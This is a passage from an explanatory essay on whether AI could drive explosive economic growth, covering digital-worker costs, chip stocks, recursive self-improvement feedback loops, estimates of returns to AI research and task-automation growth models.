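Erdil and Besiroglu take reassurance from China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% at its fastest. Growth of 30% would be only twice that peak, and AI would help with the building. They put the chance that a bottleneck in some input prevents explosive growth at between 10 and 33%. A cruder calculation, based on how often such bottlenecks have appeared in the past, gave 40%.

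### The figures for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because chips take time to install. If the software existed, all the chips sold by then would amount to about 32 million digital workers, using Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 1.6 workers per chip.

Estimates of how many human workers AI computing power could replace are very uncertain. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. OpenAI's models produced roughly 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) each day. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, so by that measure OpenAI's output would match that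 of 80 million people. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The 7 million estimate combines both approaches. Dividing the same computing power by that of a human brain gives 100,000.

These counts apply only to tasks that AI can already do. They also imply very different costs. Amazon's data centre cost $35 billion, or about $50,000 for each H100-equivalent, including the building and its power supply. The table applies that price to each estimate of how many workers a chip can replace, with a saving rate of 20%:

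| Basis for the number of workers per chip | Cost of a digital worker | Growth before wear |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, Epoch AI's central estimate | $3,400 | 85% |
| Brain computing power, Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions | $31,000 | 18% |
| Brain computing power, Epoch AI's assumptions | $240,000 | 4% |

The two brain-based rows differ mainly because Epoch AI assumes that each chip does much less useful work per second. After a loss of 23 percentage points for wear, only the first row still shows any growth at this mix of inputs. So the 2026 figures neither confirm nor rule out 30%. They show that the answer depends mostly on how many people's work one chip can do, which nobody can measure until AI systems do whole jobs.

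The stock has grown much faster than the 30% a year that the digital-worker model needs from its workforce. It tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts its average growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. But so far it has grown from a small base, and mostly because investors have been spending a rising share of output on it. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Worldwide, AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of GWP.

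The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. If worldwide AI investment kept growing at that pace while world output grew by 3% a year, it would reach a fifth of world output within about six years. From then on, spending could grow only as fast as output. Epoch AI similarly argues that the leading AI companies, which have roughly quadrupled their computing power each year, could continue at that rate only if AI began to speed up the whole economy.

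Erdil and Besiroglu assume that buying more chips doesn't make them more expensive, but in 2026 the hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but until they do, the same savings buy fewer digital workers.

### Two economies with the same production function

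Erdil and Besiroglu's model of the American economy illustrates the combined effect of these differences. It has 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and a saving rate of 20%. In the first version, all labour is human and grows by 3% a year, its biological maximum. In the other versions, the human workforce grows just as fast, but people can also spend their savings on digital workers. Each year they buy digital workers or ordinary machines, whichever earn more, and these become productive the following year. Technology in general doesn't improve, and ordinary machines never wear out.

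The first AI economy uses the original assumptions of $15,000 per worker and no wear. The second uses the 2026 data-centre cost of $31,000 and loses a third of its digital workers each year. The third is like the second, except that chips become 30% more cost-effective every year, as they have in the past. I calculated these growth rates:

| Year | Human labour only | AI at $15,000, no wear | AI at $31,000, with wear | AI at $31,000, with wear and improving chips |
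|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 91% | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 70% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 57% | 23% | 43% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 41% | 15% | 50% |
| 7 | 3.6% | 31% | 10% | 59% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 30% | 6% | 74% |
| Output after ten years | 1.4 times | 41 times | 4.9 times | 78 times |

In all three AI economies, some output is spent on workers, who then produce more output. But growth settles at a high rate in the first, falls back towards ordinary rates in the second and accelerates in the third. In the second economy, replacing worn-out chips eventually takes nearly everything that people save, and growth keeps falling after the tenth year, to below 3%.

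The third economy accelerates only because I assume its chips improve at a steady pace. If the improvement stopped after ten years, a digital worker would cost about $3,000, and growth would level off at roughly 70% a year. Whether AI could sustain the improvement or speed it up depends on the research loop. None of the columns includes inventions outside chip-making, which would raise growth in all of them.

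### Why a jump could come first

Growth in the first two AI economies starts much higher than it ends. Workers are scarce in today's economy, so each has a lot of capital to work with. At first, there is about $390,000 of capital per worker, and a new digital worker adds about $78,000 a year to output. As digital workers multiply, there is less capital for each, and a new worker adds less, eventually only about $23,000 a year in the $15,000 economy. The early burst of growth comes from relieving the shortage of workers, which can happen only once.

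The table exaggerates how quickly this could happen. In the first year, the $15,000 economy would need 267 million digital workers, about eight times as many as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could provide. Even the $31,000 economy would need four times that stock of chips. Factories couldn't deliver that many in a year, so the burst of growth would peak lower and last longer. The formula also assumes that existing lorries, offices and laboratories could immediately use any number of extra workers productively. If they couldn't, some of the growth would come only after new machines were built.

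Some digital workers would be available immediately, though, because the very large number of chips needed to train a leading model can also run it afterwards. *Counting AGIs* quotes the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who expects those chips to be able to run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. No human population has ever gained millions of trained adults as soon as someone discovered how to teach them.

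Longer running time provides another one-off gain. A person works around 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a chip can run for nearly all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu count a brain's worth of computing that runs all year as one worker, although it could work more than four times as many hours as a person. The extra hours raise output, but they can't keep increasing each year because chips that run nearly all the time have few hours left to add.

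Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how much automation itself would raise output if digital workers couldn't do everything. In their example, AI makes nine tenths of all tasks almost free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. People move from the automated tasks to the remaining tenth, so each remaining task gets ten times as much labour. The abundance of everything else multiplies output by another ten, making the economy a hundred times as large. If a quarter of tasks remained and the elasticity were only a third, output would still rise eightfold.

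Those factors assume unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, which is far too few for that assumption to hold. If AI brought only nine times as much labour as people now put into each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with every task automated. So the size of the jump would depend on how many chips existed when capable AI arrived.

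The growth rate also depends on how long the jump takes. A hundredfold rise in 18 years means growth of about 30% a year, while the same rise over 40 years means 12%. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that long delays could keep growth below the explosive threshold throughout. Economists call such a one-time rise a level effect, because it makes the economy larger without permanently raising its growth rate.

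### Where growth could fall below the historical curve

In Roodman's model of world history, the growth rate rises by 46% with each doubling of output. An economy that started at 3% a year on that curve would be growing by about 7% a year once it was 4.9 times as large. The second AI economy reaches that size in ten years instead of about 35, but by then it is growing by 6% a year and slowing down. The first AI economy doesn't fall below the curve until its twelfth year, when it is about 70 times its original size and still growing by 30% a year.

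These comparisons leave out new ideas, which drive the acceleration on the historical curve. An AI economy with few fixed factors could accelerate at least as strongly if its researchers were as useful in large numbers as people have been. But growth would slow down, or accelerate less, as the economy got larger if AI copies duplicated much of each other's work, if construction delays lengthened with each expansion, or if energy or a mineral became scarce while everything else multiplied.

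Expensive robots, short-lived chips and owners who prefer consuming to investing keep growth lower at every size of the economy. An economy with a positive B could still overcome them, and would do so sooner if chips continued to improve by 30% a year. In the third AI economy, that improvement is enough to outweigh having to replace a third of the workforce every year.

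## Feedback loops in which AI improves AI

A farmer who invented a better plough could help feed more people, but it took almost two decades before the extra children were old enough to invent anything. An AI system that finds a better algorithm can put it to use within weeks or months, and the same chips then do the work of more AI researchers. The pre-industrial economy had no close equivalent, because people couldn't redesign their own brains.

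Suppose AI systems did all the research on AI. The amount of research would then be the product of three numbers:

research effort = number of chips × computing power per chip × software efficiency

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work AI gets out of a given amount of computing. Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the number of AI researchers. More research or spending can raise each of the three numbers, so there are three loops.

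| Loop | What accumulates | Time for one round | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better algorithms | Weeks to months | Harder improvements, experiments |
| Chip design | Better designs and manufacturing methods | A year or more | Physics, time to make new chips |
| Chip production | Chips, factories, power stations | Months to install chips, years to build factories | Energy, money, demand |

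Software has improved quickly even with people doing most of the research. Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that training a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was 700 times more efficient in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Some gains run out soon, though. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed.

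Chip design has an even better record. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. It describes this as a fivefold gain for each doubling of investment, but the correct figure is about 27-fold. An 18-fold rise is about four doublings and a million-fold rise is about twenty, so each doubling of investment went with almost five doublings of computing power. But a better design doesn't improve the chips already in use, so the gains come only after new ones are manufactured and installed.

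The feedback loop in chip production needs no new ideas. AI companies sell the work their chips do and use the revenue to buy more chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading companies have increased their computing power about 3- to 4-fold a year and their revenue 4- to 5-fold, so revenue has kept up with computing power. This doesn't prove that the chips caused the revenue growth, since the software improved too and investors paid for many of the chips in advance. Local opposition can slow the loop. In the United States, it helped to stop at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

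### When software progress accelerates on fixed chips

With the number and quality of chips fixed, research effort R is proportional to software efficiency A. The research relation for technology in general can describe software as well:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here λ again describes how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Software progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

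This is the general condition, B = λ − βf, with f = 1 because everything except software is fixed. If λ is 1 and r is 0.7, β is about 1.43 and B is −0.43, so software progress slows down. In an economy with the same λ and β where fixed inputs received only 30% of income, B would be 0.57 and growth would accelerate. Capital doesn't grow in the software loop as it does in that economy, so the loop needs a much higher return on research to accelerate.

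If research effort R grows at a steady rate, the research relation implies that software efficiency A rises as R^r. Cumulative effort, meaning all the research done so far, grows in step with R, so each doubling of it multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, and continues at a steady rate if efficiency exactly doubles.

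For example, suppose AI researchers have done 100 units of research so far and now do 10 a month. At that pace, another 100 units take ten months. If software efficiency has doubled by then, they do 20 units a month, and the next doubling, which takes 200 units, also needs ten months. If efficiency has risen 2.3-fold, they do 23 units a month and need only about nine months. If it has risen 1.6-fold, they need more than twelve. With λ = 1, the pattern is as follows:

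| Return to software research (r) | Gain in efficiency from doubling cumulative research | Time for the next doubling of research | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 52% longer | never |
| 0.7 | 1.6-fold | 23% longer | never |
| 1 | 2-fold | the same | never |
| 1.2 | 2.3-fold | 13% shorter | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 4-fold | 50% shorter | 2 years |

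The first two rows show that AI can do all the research and still progress more slowly every year. An intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in what AI can do, therefore doesn't have to follow once a machine can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

The last column also assumes that a round of the loop has no minimum length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that economists' models make growth to infinity look easier than it is, partly because they neglect the time each round takes. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Software efficiency might double in the first round, quadruple in the second and rise eightfold in the third. If that pattern continued, efficiency after six rounds would be about two million times its starting level. This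 growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency remains finite at every date.

### Estimates of the return to software research

Estimates of r again come from dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives r = 1, exactly on the boundary. They are fairly open about how uncertain this is. They list several measurements of software progress, and dividing each by the same growth in research effort gives very different returns:

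| Software progress per year | What it measures | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The denominator of r is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Counting only staff, and assuming their number doubles each year, would give an r of about 1.6 even with threefold progress.

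*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that the loop could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. 80,000 Hours similarly says that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it. It cites Davidson's March 2025 estimate that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. If a year of progress triples the number of digital workers, three years' worth would turn 10 million into 270 million without any new chips. The gain would then tail off as software research ran into other limits.

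All of these estimates of r come from a period when the number of researchers and the supply of chips for their experiments grew together. If the stock of chips were fixed, only the number of researchers would grow.

### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers use most of their computing power for experiments. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training runs of models it released. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold but the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, many of the new researchers might be unable to test their ideas.

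How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps effective research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress then slows down, whatever r was in the past, because improvements keep getting harder. If the elasticity is above 1, enough careful thinking can eventually replace experiments, and the condition r > 1 still applies. If it is exactly 1 and thinking accounts for half of research effort, the condition becomes r > 2. Only the highest estimate in the table would meet that condition, and only barely.

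In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both also co-wrote, describes the results as inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive, or simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

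One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. An algorithm that halves the computing needed to train a test model lets the same chips run twice as many tests. But the reply fails if researchers can only learn what they need from models as large as the ones they plan to release. Some evidence for this comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that software progress has been considerably faster for large models than for small ones. The paper illustrates the worry with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability is training computing T multiplied by either T or the level of software A, whichever is smaller. With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A raises it to 10,000, but doubling A again has no effect without more chips to increase T.

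Trammell adds that time can be a bottleneck even with plenty of chips. Some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs in parallel but don't shorten any of them. Researchers can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters, each either on or off, has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings.

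To illustrate the problem of AI copies that think alike, he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects this problem to ease, since developers can alter AI models much more easily than anyone can alter a brain. AIs doing research might also develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and they won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which additional agents start to duplicate each other's work.

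In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve on a record from March 2026. The models made only small contributions, but people had already optimised the program they started from 78 times.

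Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help with an apple harvest. Many observers have noticed that the agents mostly pick the low-hanging fruit. If so, early gains from automated research are weak evidence about r, because an agent can quickly make the easy improvements that people had not bothered with and then stop.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a related way for progress to stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient cuts the total computing needed by just under half. Progress accelerates for a while, then stops until AI can improve the other process too.

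### Research fields that help each other

Chip designers need software, programmers need chips, and both need money from the rest of the economy. Studying each feedback loop separately therefore underestimates its strength. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model the economy as a network of research fields in which progress and automation in one field make research in the others more productive. They use "explosive growth" to mean super-exponential growth at any speed.

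Their condition uses a table in which each entry gives the percentage by which one field's yearly progress rises when technology in another field, or in the same one, is 1% better. Progress means absolute improvement, so with a single field, the growth rate rises only if 1% better technology brings more than 1% more progress. With several fields, the table's dominant eigenvalue combines all the direct and indirect effects within and between fields into a single number, and growth accelerates if that number is greater than 1.

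Suppose that 1% better software raises yearly software progress by 0.5%, and 1% better chips raise yearly chip progress by 0.5%. Each field would slow down without help from the other. But if 1% better chips also raise software progress by 0.4%, and 1% better software raises chip progress by 0.9%, both fields accelerate. This is because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is 0.5 + √(0.4 × 0.9) = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. If both cross-effects were 0.4%, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and both fields would slow down.

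This example covers only the technological loop. The full condition also includes the economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Automating research strengthens both loops. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by the same team in World Commerce Review, states the condition in terms of money. Every dollar spent on running AI must eventually produce more than a dollar of output, including all the indirect effects of better technology.

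In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of all other sectors makes growth become infinite, a point called a singularity, within six years. By contrast, in Trammell and Korinek's model, where research is automated but humans still do the production, output per person may end up growing by only half a percent a year. The results differ presumably in part because the simulation relies on fields where research has been unusually productive. The ratio of λ to β is perhaps 1 for software and about 5 for chips, compared with one third in Trammell and Korinek's example.

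The six-year figure depends on software research being fully automated, so it doesn't predict when a singularity would happen in the real world. Davidson and colleagues also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The result therefore depends heavily on the speed of automation, which is one of the hardest things to predict. The simulation is most useful as evidence that a little automation outside software can matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence about timing, because Trammell's doubts about unlimited parallel research also apply here.

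### How strong the loop was in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Halperin also co-authored, finds that the current loop is too weak to keep accelerating without outside help. The two results are compatible because the simulation assumes full automation, while the later paper measures the loop when people still direct the research.

Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests of AI models. Doubling the efficiency of software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, so a one-point gain, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made over Opus 4.7, requires roughly 15% better software. With r = 1, software improves by 15% only if cumulative research also grows by 15%. For progress to accelerate with all other inputs fixed, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research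 effort by more than 15%.

To estimate how much models help, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. To reach that threshold over the whole period, AI would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive.

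The authors think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies to people's tasks, while much of the cost of research is computing. If salaries are a third of the cost, which is one estimate for training AI models, a fourfold gain raises total research effort by only about 3% per point.

Other assumptions push the result the opposite way. If the entire fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, recent models would have added about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%. So the finding that the loop is too weak depends heavily on a few numbers that nobody outside the AI companies can check. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

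The calculation also leaves out economic loops. If one more ECI point adds 9% to research effort, the software loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, and in the paper's full condition economic loops can supply the remaining 0.4. If one more point raised a company's revenue by 6%, and its stock of training chips grew in proportion, that alone would add about 0.39, before counting any additional chips for experiments. Whether revenue responds so strongly to capability is unknown, and the paper leaves this estimate for later work. It focuses on the software loop partly because larger economic loops take longer.

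The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong as it is just to sustain itself. The 3% figure supports a similar conclusion, since it is about a fifth of the threshold. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that he may be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have before him.

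### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code by hand in 2021 and began copying short pieces of code from chatbots in 2023. By 2025, coding agents were writing and editing entire files. The company also reports that its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

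At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, summarises another OpenAI report that shows its researchers using such agents far more than before. These figures show that AI companies rely on AI for a growing part of their work. They are weaker evidence about r, because eight times as much code might bring only slightly more progress, and a company can devote 100 times as much computing to agents without learning 100 times as fast.

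The pace of progress itself is better evidence. METR was able to investigate Anthropic from the inside for several months and published a report in late 2026, after both Cunningham's calculation and Naam's essay. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on certain tasks as in previous years, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration could be due to AI's growing role in research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

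METR saw no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of several bottlenecks from the published version. The steady speed-up is visible only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Progress in public models alone could be interpreted as a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz mentions one researcher who had predicted progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz also says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

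A loop below the threshold can still double the speed of progress, because it amplifies progress from other causes, such as more chips. If the loop has 60% of the strength needed to reach the threshold, every 1% of progress from other causes leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Progress would be 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, but it would not keep accelerating. With a loop as weak as Naam estimates, progress would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

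If 80% of a doubling came from AI, the loop made progress 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.44. This is closer to Cunningham's 9% than to Naam's estimate, though the bottom of METR's range would still fit Naam's. The comparison is crude, since one year is too short to distinguish a lasting change from a burst. If AI quadrupled research effort once and then gave no further help, with λ and β both equal to 1, software would at first improve four times as fast, but progress would return to its old pace once software was four times as efficient. Several more years of data, preferably with slower growth in chips, would show whether the faster progress lasts.

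### Faster AI progress and faster economic growth

None of these measurements concerns the growth of gross world product. The software loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, even if it is good at little else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. An AI system can test thousands of small changes to a program in a day and measure exactly how much each one speeds it up, but it may take months or years to find out whether a new business strategy or medical treatment worked. Progress could therefore accelerate in programming and mathematics while remaining slow in most of the economy.

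Even if algorithms improved at an accelerating rate, broad capabilities would accelerate with them only if each improvement kept helping about as much as the last. If better algorithms helped less and less with tasks outside computing, perhaps because there was too little data to learn from, the acceleration might never reach output. But results in one area may spread to others. The authors mention that an AI system trying to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

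So far, AI has had little effect on output. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Most of their firms were presumably using AI to assist employees, so the survey doesn't show what would happen if machines could replace workers altogether.

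80,000 Hours expects a software explosion to fade once additional thinking is no longer worth its cost, for example when everyone has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision. For output to keep growing quickly, AI would also have to control machines that build power stations, chip factories and more machines.

The economy could also accelerate without a software explosion. If r were below 1, software progress would keep slowing on a fixed stock of chips, but higher output could still pay for more chips and robots, which could do research in every field. 80,000 Hours describes two groups of forecasters. One expects a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, with robots and factories following later. The other expects little from software alone and a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven mainly by chips and robots.

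## Slow tasks, demand and the measurement of output

A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises a recent article by Charles Jones that makes this comparison. Computing had a strong feedback loop of its own, since engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, yet growth in American income per person stayed near 2% a year.

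### Two tasks that need each other

Suppose everything an economy makes requires two tasks, and let a and b be the amounts of each that get done. Output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

The elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 0.5. Whenever it is below 1, the economy can't do without either task. At first a and b are both 1, and so is output. AI then multiplies a, while b stays at 1:

| Amount of task a | Output | Share of spending on task a | Growth next year if a rises by 30% |
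|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 2% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.2% |

Output never rises above 2, however large a becomes. As task a becomes abundant, its price falls so far that people spend less and less on it. Once it makes up only 1% of spending, a further 30% increase in a adds very little to output. Even if a grew hyperbolically and became infinite on some date, output on that date would be 2.

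Once a has reached 10, doubling it raises output from 1.82 to 1.90, while doubling b instead raises output to 3.33. If b improves by 2% a year, total growth falls towards 2% no matter how fast a grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones grow.

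The limit is 2 if the people who used to do task a do no other work. If they all move to task b and are just as good at it, b doubles, and output can approach 4.

### From some tasks to all tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extend this reasoning to an economy with a great many tasks. (The two Joneses are Charles and Benjamin, who reviewed Davidson's report.) People can do every task in their model, but machines can do only those that someone has automated. Let m be the share of automated tasks, K the number of machines and L the number of people. With an elasticity of 0.5 and constant technology, output is

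Y = 1 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

Each automated task gets K/m machines, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − m) people. The shares are squared because each one also serves as a weight in the total.

Suppose inventors automate half of all tasks and then stop. People go on building machines, so the first term shrinks towards zero and output rises towards L/(1 − m)², which is four times what the same people could produce without machines. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth temporarily, because the limit depends only on the number of people and the share of tasks left to them. The limit can still be very high, at 100 times the output of the all-human economy if machines do 90% of tasks and 10,000 times if they do 99%.

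If automation continues, the limit on output keeps rising. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, the limit rises by about 2% a year. Output can then grow steadily even if neither the population nor the quality of the machines changes, because the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. In a simulation of this kind, the share of automated tasks approaches 100%, but machines' share of income levels off at about a third. Workers still earn two thirds because they do the tasks that are scarce. As in the 20th century, there is a great deal of automation but no acceleration. This result requires automation to be slow enough relative to investment, since otherwise machines' share of income can approach 100%.

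With m equal to 1, the second term disappears and output is proportional to the number of machines, which output itself can increase. There is no limit any more. If technology also improves at a constant rate g, and the economy reinvests a fraction s of output, growth (before wear) is

growth rate of output = g + s · A

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of machines. If A is 0.5, s is 20% and g is 2%, the economy grows by 12% a year. After 35 years A has doubled, and growth is 22%. If machines also do all the research, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time.

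An economy with 99% automation eventually behaves quite differently from one with 100%, because the remaining human tasks hold back its growth. But even at 30% a year, output takes about 18 years to rise a hundredfold. An economy that had automated nearly everything could therefore grow explosively for decades before reaching that limit, as long as people could move into the remaining tasks and do them well.

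The same reasoning applies to research, where experiments are one example of a slow task. Automating a fixed share of research tasks raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If automation continues, more human researchers work on each remaining task, which has the same effect as a growing research workforce. If machines take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year, effective research grows by about 2% a year. With a β of 3, technology then grows at a steady two thirds of a percent a year.

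All of this depends on an elasticity below 1. If it is exactly 1, automating a large enough share of tasks can make output infinite. If it is above 1, growth can explode without any further automation, because plentiful machines can make up for a shortage of people. Aghion and his co-authors see this as one reason to think the elasticity is below 1, since machines have been plentiful for a long time and growth has not exploded.

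### How large the slow tasks are

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, call the essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely good at part of the economy and everything else stays as it is. If that part now receives a share s of income and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

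(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s and σ both equal to 0.5, this gives the limit of 2 from the example above. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, accounts for about a third. The gains are as follows:

| Infinitely productive part | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
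| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which is close to the average estimate in a review of studies on capital and labour. Other recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. They also point out that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income that goes to owners of computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, cheaper computing should have raised that share.

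The 19% gain from unlimited cognitive work is an underestimate, because the formula assumes that displaced workers do not take other jobs. If they all moved to physical work and doubled the amount of labour there, the gain would be 48%. If people then built enough machines to restore the old ratio of capital to output, the economy would end up 2.7 times as large. Both figures assume that an accountant would make as good a nurse or electrician as the people already doing those jobs, so the true gain probably lies between 19% and the 2.7-fold rise. Even that rise, spread over 20 years, would be growth of 5% a year, which is fast but far from explosive.

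### How quickly the slow tasks disappear

Jones and Tonetti then let automation continue. They estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If machines had kept improving but taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

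The authors got the automated shares by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they describe as a "heroic measurement". If automation had been only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines might have improved just 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, so the historical part of the argument depends heavily on these answers.

Their forecast assumes that automation helps research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have in private business generally, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. Growth then keeps rising slowly towards a long-run rate of 19% a year. The feedback between automation and research has a strength of 0.95 in this scenario, and growth would accelerate without limit if it were above 1. A small error in the estimates could therefore completely change the forecast for the distant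 future while hardly affecting the next fifty years.

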